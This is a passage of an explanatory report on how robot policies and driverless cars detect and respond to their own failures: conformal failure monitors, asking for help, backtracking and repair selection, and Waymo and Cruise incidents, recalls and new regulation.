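The slow monitor is a vision-language model, such as GPT-4o. It receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is failing. GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to respond. Sentinel raises an alarm if either monitor does.

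Agia tested Sentinel on policies that had each learned a single task. These are the results for two robots closing a box in simulation, with boxes of familiar and unfamiliar sizes, and for a real robot pushing a chair:

| Task | Monitor | Failures detected | Successful runs without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box, simulated | Comparison of plans | 99% | 94% |
| Box, simulated | GPT-4o | 77% | 91% |
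| Box, simulated | Both (Sentinel) | 100% | 87% |
| Chair, real | Comparison of plans | 80% | 90% |
| Chair, real | GPT-4o | 90% | 100% |
| Chair, real | Both (Sentinel) | 100% | 90% |

The second monitor matters more when robots fail smoothly. In simulated tests with mostly task progression failures, comparing plans detected only 44% of failures, while Sentinel detected 93%. The chair test had only ten failed runs and ten successful ones, so its figures are rough. A monitor that detects 74% of failures in the long run would still catch all ten about 5% of the time.

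Agia also tried three detectors that measured how much the robot's observations differed from those in earlier successful runs. The policy still succeeded 41% of the time with boxes of unfamiliar sizes, but these detectors raised an alarm on every successful run, while Sentinel raised one on 10% of them.

The threshold for Sentinel's fast monitor limits false alarms to about 5% if new runs resemble the calibration runs. Agia set the threshold using only successful runs, so it gives no guarantee about missed failures. Sentinel detects failures as they happen but does not predict them.

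### Reading the policy's internal state

Other monitors use the features that the policy computes before it chooses an action. SentryVLA (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) calculates the Mahalanobis distance between the current features and those from successful runs or demonstrations. Lyu and colleagues tested it on π0, a widely used VLA, in the simulated benchmark LIBERO. Of 600 runs on LIBERO-Object, one of the benchmark's four sets of tasks, the monitor flagged 159, only 3 of which succeeded. It flagged all 65 runs that reached an unsafe state but missed 103 of the 259 failures.

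The same distance was much less useful on other tasks. Lyu and colleagues measured the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance. For tasks left out of the monitor's fitting data, it was 0.97 on LIBERO-Object but 0.58 on LIBERO-Spatial. On LIBERO-Spatial it was just as low for tasks the monitor had been fitted on, so unfamiliar tasks can't explain the low score. The failures there probably produce features much like those of successful runs. Three competing detectors also scored close to chance.

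On a real arm, the area under the curve was 0.91 over 240 runs. In a second hardware test, the researchers put the target object out of reach so that the arm would stretch towards its limits. Without the monitor, the arm's built-in safety system had to stop it in all 20 runs. With the monitor, the safety system had to stop it in only 4, because the monitor halted the other 16 first. No run in this test could have succeeded, so the test could not measure false alarms.

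SentryVLA also tries to prevent failures. The policy proposes ten actions, a second model predicts how far each one is from what a human demonstrator would have done, and the robot carries out the one with the smallest predicted distance. This raised success on LIBERO-Object from 56% to 73%, compared with 66% for averaging the ten actions. Conformal calibration turns each prediction into an upper bound by adding the same amount to all ten, so it doesn't affect the choice. The bound holds for a candidate drawn at random, not for the one the system selects.

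Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, train a monitor on both successful and failed runs. Each label applies to a whole run, but a robot may grasp a carrot perfectly and then miss the bowl. Labelling every moment of that run as a failure would train the monitor to flag good grasps as failures. Their training method instead uses two weaker constraints. The highest warning score in a failed run must exceed the highest score in a successful run by a set margin. Within a failed run, the average score must also be higher after the sharpest rise than before it.

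On long LIBERO tasks, this raised the monitor's balanced accuracy by about 19 percentage points compared with labelling every moment. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so 50% is chance. The monitor takes about a millisecond per step. A small vision-language model judging the same task from video took 2.3 seconds, and its accuracy was 71%, compared with 84% for the monitor.

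### Stopping or asking a person

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop, but then every false alarm ends a task that the robot would have completed. Park and colleagues set their thresholds to allow alarms on 15% to 25% of successful runs. In one of their tests, π0 succeeded 84% of the time. If a monitor raised false alarms on 20% of those successes, 1,000 runs would include about 168 needless stops and at most 158 justified ones.

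A robot can instead ask for help before it acts. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, describe a system called KnowNo for robots that use a language model to plan. Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo works as follows:

1. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
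2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The researchers use conformal prediction to set the threshold. For a target success rate of 85%, they find a threshold that the correct option's probability reaches in slightly more than 85% of a set of labelled scenarios. Suppose this threshold is 20%. If the model gives the plastic bowl 60% and the metal bowl 30%, both reach the threshold, so the robot asks which one to use. If the model gives them 85% and 10%, the robot goes ahead with the plastic bowl because it is the only option above the threshold.

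For plans with several steps, the calibration uses the lowest probability the model gives to any correct step in the plan, so the guarantee applies to the whole task rather than to each step separately. Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration scenarios and tested the system in simulation and on real robots. It reached the chosen success rates with 10–24% less human help than the comparison methods.

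KnowNo's guarantee, like other conformal guarantees, can fail under distribution shift. It also assumes that the person always chooses correctly, and it covers only the choice of what to do. If the robot picks the right bowl and then drops it, KnowNo cannot detect the failure.

### Backtracking and retrying

Landeg and Tambe's method, Backtrack, lets a robot try again without help. A small network reads the policy's internal features and estimates the probability that the run will fail. When this probability exceeds a threshold, the controller moves the arm back along its recent path and returns control to the unchanged policy. The controller retraces the movements the arm actually made, not the ones the policy commanded, because an object may have blocked some of the commanded movements.

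They tested this on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long tasks, with 2,500 simulated runs for each policy. The success rate rose from 61.0% to 68.4% for SmolVLA, from 85.3% to 92.4% for π0-FAST and from 94.7% to 96.3% for π0.5. On the three sets of shorter tasks, the effects were mostly small, and in three cases the success rate fell slightly.

Retrying helps only if it rescues more runs than it spoils. If a policy fails on a share F of runs and succeeds on a share S, and backtracking rescues a fraction c of the failures and spoils a fraction b of the successes, the success rate changes by

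cF − bS

On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 already succeeded 99.2% of the time, so a recovery method that spoiled 1% of those successes would lose more than it could gain by rescuing every failure. Recovery methods therefore need a much more accurate failure detector when the policy is already good.

For π0.5, Landeg and Tambe tested the alarm on 2,772 runs held out from training, 135 of which failed. At a threshold of 0.99, it detected 80% of the failures and gave false alarms on 2% of the successes. At 0.9, it detected 96% but gave false alarms on 6.1%, or about 160 false alarms for 130 real ones. On LIBERO-Long, the lower threshold halved the benefit of a short retreat. With a longer, variable retreat, it lowered the success rate to 1.9 points below the policy alone, possibly because the retreats took up so much of the allowed time.

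Backtracking returns the arm to an earlier position but leaves displaced objects where they are, and the arm may push them further as it retreats. The method also hasn't run on a physical robot, where a dropped glass would make a second attempt impossible.

### Choosing a repair by predicting its outcome

An alarm does not show which response would help. Moving the arm back is useless if the robot can't see the object, and a new camera angle doesn't help if the gripper has closed on empty air. *ForkCast* (Wen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares three options at regular intervals instead of relying on an alarm: continuing with the policy's plan, moving the camera and asking the policy for a new plan, or using a conventional motion planner to grasp the object again. For each option, a learned world model predicts the features of the scene 64 control steps ahead, and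 a second network scores the predicted progress. The robot carries out the option with the highest score.

Wen and colleagues tested this with π0.5 on five simulated tasks. In some runs they hid the target object behind a thin pillar, and in others they moved it by 4 cm during the task. The table compares ForkCast with whichever of the two repairs worked better on a fixed schedule. In the last column, the system tried every option from the same state and chose the one that made the most progress.

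| Condition | Policy alone | Better fixed repair | ForkCast | Choice with known outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 53% | 70% | 77% | 83% |
| Object moved | 10% | 33% | 33% | 37% |
| Object hidden | 17% | 23% | 27% | 27% |

Over the two disturbances, ForkCast raised success from 13% (8 of 60 runs) with the policy alone to 30% (18 of 60), though with so few runs the size of the gain is uncertain. Knowing the outcomes would have raised success only to 32%, so better predictions would add little without better repairs or a better policy. Success also rose without any disturbance, which suggests that needless repairs did little harm overall.

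ForkCast also improved success on a real two-armed robot that moved a sponge and inserted a can into an opening, after further training on 360 short runs on that robot. It did so in all four settings, with 30 trials per method in each. But each decision took 1.4 seconds of computation in a separate timing test, and raising the camera took about five seconds more. This would be too slow for a robot that has to catch a falling object.

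### Repairing what the policy sees

Sometimes a policy fails only because its camera images are wrong. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the images change as the arm's known movements imply. If the arm has moved 10 cm but the image has not changed, the image is probably out of date. The system then identifies the likely problem, constructs a corrected image and checks the resulting actions before the robot carries them out.

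Yu and colleagues tested it on π0 in simulation, with 2,000 runs for each figure:

| Disturbance | Success without ActFovea | Success with ActFovea |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 93.8% |
| Pattern over part of the images | 49.3% | 90.3% |
| Images three frames late | 76.2% | 86.0% |
| Actions drifting off course | 83.1% | 90.1% |

When the images froze, ActFovea stopped the robot in all 2,000 runs, after an average of two more small movements. Without ActFovea, the policy kept moving the robot and completed 3% of the tasks. A simpler rule that stopped the robot whenever images were old cut the success rate with late images from 76.2% to zero. The rule detected the delay correctly, but stopping was far too strict a response, because the policy could often complete the task despite the delay.

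A repair can also do harm if the system misidentifies the disturbance. When the researchers removed the step that identifies the type of disturbance, the success rate with the pattern fell to 41.7%, below that of the policy alone. They also designed the repairs for the disturbances they tested. Removing the pattern, for example, requires clean images from the start of the run, so it would not help if the camera was dirty from the beginning.

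### Monitors outside their own competence

Most of these monitors are learned models or have thresholds fitted to data, so they can fail on unfamiliar inputs too. Park and colleagues tested many monitors on tasks not used to fit them. The table shows balanced accuracy for π0 on LIBERO-10 (also called LIBERO-Long) and for π0.5 on VLABench, a second simulated benchmark.

| Monitor | LIBERO-10, familiar tasks | LIBERO-10, new tasks | VLABench, familiar tasks | VLABench, new tasks |
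|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel's comparison of plans | 62% | 49% | 62% | 59% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 79% | 63% | 64% | 61% |
| SAFE-MLP, trained on whole-run labels | 87% | 80% | 79% | 64% |
| Park and colleagues' monitor | 89% | 89% | 86% | 71% |

Comparing plans worked far better in Agia's own tests. One likely reason is that Agia calibrated it separately for each task, whereas here one monitor had to cover many tasks, which may differ in how much a successful policy changes its plans. Park and colleagues' monitor performed best, and on a real arm it scored 91% and 97% on two groups of new tasks. But these tasks used the same robot and the same kind of scene as the training runs, so they don't show how well the monitor would work with a different camera or kitchen.

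Guarantees also weaken on new tasks. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, calculated limits on the rates of missed failures and false alarms. On new tasks, these limits held in up to 86% of runs with their monitor and in at most 21% with the others they tested. Even with their monitor, an operator couldn't treat the limits as guaranteed.

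One remedy is to prepare the monitor for shifts in advance. *SAFECAST* (2026) notes that developers generally calibrate monitors on unshifted data, and finds that training and calibrating them on deliberately altered scenes makes them more robust. *VLA-Scope* (2026) gives the monitor a prediction of the kind of shift the robot faces. Both depend on the designer anticipating the relevant kinds of shift.

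Performance can also vary widely between shifts. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an average area under the curve of 0.87 over 12 sets of altered LIBERO tasks, but only 0.64 on one of them.

A monitor that uses the policy's features is also vulnerable to feature collapse, which can make an unfamiliar scene look familiar. A separate vision-language model does not depend on those features, but it is slower and may also fail on the same scene. ActFovea's checks rely on the geometry of the arm and the timing of the images, which stay valid in an unfamiliar kitchen. But they can detect only physical inconsistencies, so they would miss the error if the robot smoothly put the wrong cup on the shelf, because the images would still match the arm's movements.

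## Driverless cars and the fallback of stopping

A driverless car that gets into trouble can usually stop, as a robot arm can, but it stops on a public road, where it may block an ambulance or be hit from behind. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so its designers have to decide in advance what it should do in these situations.

The usual terms come from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which defines levels of driving automation. A car's operational design domain is the conditions in which it is designed to drive, which may be limited to certain roads, speeds, weather or times of day. If the car leaves this domain, or a malfunction prevents it from driving reliably, a fallback begins. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4, the system must bring the car to a minimal risk condition without help. SAE International defines this as a "stable, stopped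 condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue.

The fallback starts only if the system detects that it is needed. Some changes, such as bad weather or hidden lane markings, may be brief enough for the car to handle without it. SAE International leaves the driving system to determine when such a change requires the fallback, so a system that misjudges the conditions may keep driving.

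The definition also allows a car to return to its depot, leave the traffic lanes, or stop where it is. In an essay for Stanford CIS (2022), a research centre at Stanford's law school, Bryant Walker Smith argued that this makes the definition circular. If a minimal risk condition is whatever stop a car can manage, then any car that reliably stops is Level 4, and Level 3 no longer exists.

Smith proposes separating the attainable condition, the best the system can do in its current state, from the expected condition, the best a fully working system could do in the same car and traffic. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, both conditions may be a stop in the lane. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors needed to find a path to the roadside, the attainable condition may be a stop in the lane, but the expected condition is still a stop at the roadside. The system has therefore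 failed, even if it reached the best condition it could. Like Herlihy and Wing's weaker specification, the expected condition is fixed in advance, and a poor design does not make it easier to meet.

### Four responses to uncertainty

A car can respond to a difficult situation in several ways before or instead of stopping, and each depends on something different.

| Response | What it depends on |
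|---|---|
| Continue slowly | A hazard that a lower speed makes safe |
| Ask remote staff for advice | A data connection and a free member of staff |
| Pull over | A clear space and an accurate picture of the surroundings |
| Stop in the lane | Working brakes and other drivers who can avoid the car |

On 20 April 2026, an empty car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but wrongly continued at a lower speed. Better detection alone would not have solved this problem, because the car had already detected the water. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that a recall followed.

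Remote assistants give advice but do not steer or brake. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. An assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed.

Pulling over can itself cause harm. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash.

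Smith would normally expect a car to leave the traffic lanes, because that is usually safer than stopping in them. In this case the car would have done less harm by blocking the lane, but its choice depended on its interpretation of the crash, which was wrong.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The outage affected about 130,000 customers at its afternoon peak, according to Smart Cities Dive.

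Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the reply before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and had no notable problems for the first few hours.

Waymo (2026) described what happened next in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above their usual level. Replies took longer, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and began to park the cars or send them back to depots. It restarted the service the next day, except where the power was still off.

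The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City staff made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

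Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more between noon and 11 pm, in an area where 829 of its cars had been driving, or almost two stops per car on average. The authority's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis therefore counts stops rather than cars. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. The remainder is consistent with the authority's count of 63 cases in which somebody had to retrieve a car manually.

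These figures don't show how badly the cars obstructed traffic, since a two-minute stop counts the same as an hour-long one. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked the roads.

Outside experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connections, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. Waymo instead attributed the problem to the backlog of requests. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars.

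The order in which staff answer requests may also matter. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. If an assistant answers a car that is stuck behind another waiting car, neither can move. A badly managed queue can therefore add to the delays caused by the shortage of staff.

### How many remote staff a fleet needs

Such a backlog can form quickly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has 1,000 cars on the road and a remote assistant takes 30 seconds to answer each request.

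| Each car asks once every | Requests per hour | Assistants busy on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 500 | 4.2 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 8.3 |
| 5 minutes | 12,000 | 100 |

The company needs slightly more staff than the last column suggests. If each car makes one request every two hours, four assistants would gradually fall behind, while five could keep up on average. If each car makes one every five minutes, 100 assistants would have no spare time to clear a backlog after a busy period.

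If only five assistants are on duty when requests surge, they can answer 10 requests a minute, but 200 arrive. The queue grows until most of the fleet is in it, then levels off because waiting cars don't reach the next intersection and make new requests. If each car drives for five minutes between a reply and its next request, the queue stops growing when only 50 cars are moving, since they make 10 requests a minute. The other 950 cars stand still, and each waits about 95 minutes for a reply. With 50 assistants, half the fleet would be waiting at any time, for about five minutes per request.

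Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. At the hearing, the company declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures.

A small team is enough as long as cars run into trouble independently, but in a blackout, hundreds of cars have the same problem within an hour.

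Waymo's main remedy is to reduce requests. Its staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo director, said these cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). An internal alert also warns the company when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. In the example, going from one request every five minutes to one an hour would cut the number of busy assistants from 100 to about 8.

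This remedy removes a safety check. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and it reports that they worked in smaller outages. Dropping them adds little risk only if the assistants rarely corrected the car's own choice.

The new system would also help if the mobile network failed during a blackout, provided the cars had already received the information. Koopman called the blackout a preview of what would happen after an earthquake. The system would help less in that case, since an earthquake could damage roads as well as traffic lights, and a car that can't reach anyone or interpret the road ahead would still need a safe place to stop.

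### Cars that should have stopped

In 2026, some of Waymo's cars kept driving on freeways when they should have stopped. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that they drove into closed sections at least 13 times, six in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May. Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities in May and recalled 3,871 cars in June. According to the recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, and some gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

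The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a federal recall notice that lists at least eight times cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to keep cars away from such lanes. A few days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

Another Waymo car tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. This may give workers time to remove debris or clear a crash. Most drivers work out that they should stay behind the police car, even if they have never seen a traffic break. The Waymo car had only the police car's unusual behaviour to go on, since there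 was no closed lane or road sign to detect.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV cited the traffic break and an incident in which three cars entered a construction zone on Highway 101, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo replied that the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. To return to California's freeways, it must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

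Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The freeway recall had no final fix by 28 November (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*), so the cars were still staying off freeways. Waymo planned to continue freeway tests with a trained specialist on board (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

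More remote staff would have helped in the blackout, but they can't help a car that drives into a closed lane without requesting help. Making Waymo's cars more cautious would keep them out of some closed lanes, but they would also stop needlessly more often. Any abstention threshold involves the same trade-off. To reduce both kinds of failure, Waymo has to make its cars better at distinguishing roads they can use from roads they can't.

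The two problems also overlap. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections. A car that crosses dark intersections without asking for confirmation depends more on its own ability to recognise an officer's signals, and weakness in that ability led to the second November recall.

The freeway ban avoids part of the detection problem, because a car that fails to recognise a row of cones can still look up on a map whether a road is a freeway. Passengers lose their freeway rides but keep a slower service on ordinary streets. The ban is therefore a form of graceful degradation for the whole fleet, although it came only after repeated failures and the cars did not trigger it.

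### Rules on blocking emergency crews

California adopted new rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The rules also set training standards for remote staff and let the DMV restrict where, how fast and in what weather a company's cars may drive. Some provisions take effect in stages.

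Texas has also tightened its rules after robotaxis blocked emergency crews. Companies will need a licence and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* describes a video of a Waymo car in Austin blocking a street that emergency crews were trying to use during a mass shooting.

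In July, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, warned robotaxi companies that their cars must not obstruct emergency crews. It gave them until the end of the month to make the necessary changes, according to Twin Cities News Talk's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026).

A 30-second limit on answering calls would have greatly shortened the dispatcher's 53-minute wait. A two-minute limit on sending an instruction is less certain to work, because a car boxed in by traffic or other robotaxis can't carry out the instruction. Companies therefore still need people who can reach a stranded car quickly. In December, emergency crews moved at least two of the cars themselves, and the city and Waymo agree that the company relies too much on these crews.

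Smith's proposal would apply earlier, to the stop itself. After the blackout, Smith wrote that a car is arguably Level 3 instead of Level 4 if it pauses in a traffic lane to wait for advice where a human driver would not. Under the present definition, a company can count the same pause as a successful fallback.

### The crash record

Waymo's cars may still be much safer than human drivers overall. At the March hearing, the company said its cars had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco. If that is right, taking the cars off the road because of the blackout could cause more harm than it prevents.

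The figure is Waymo's own, and the company notes in a filing with the Public Utilities Commission that its published comparison covers only surface streets. The comparison therefore provides no evidence about freeways, where the November failures happened. It also leaves out harm that doesn't involve a crash, such as the 40-minute delay to the ambulance.

Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but the cars in a driverless fleet share software and remote staff, so they can fail together. A crash rate averaged over many ordinary days can therefore be very low even if the fleet fails badly on the rare day when every car meets the same problem.
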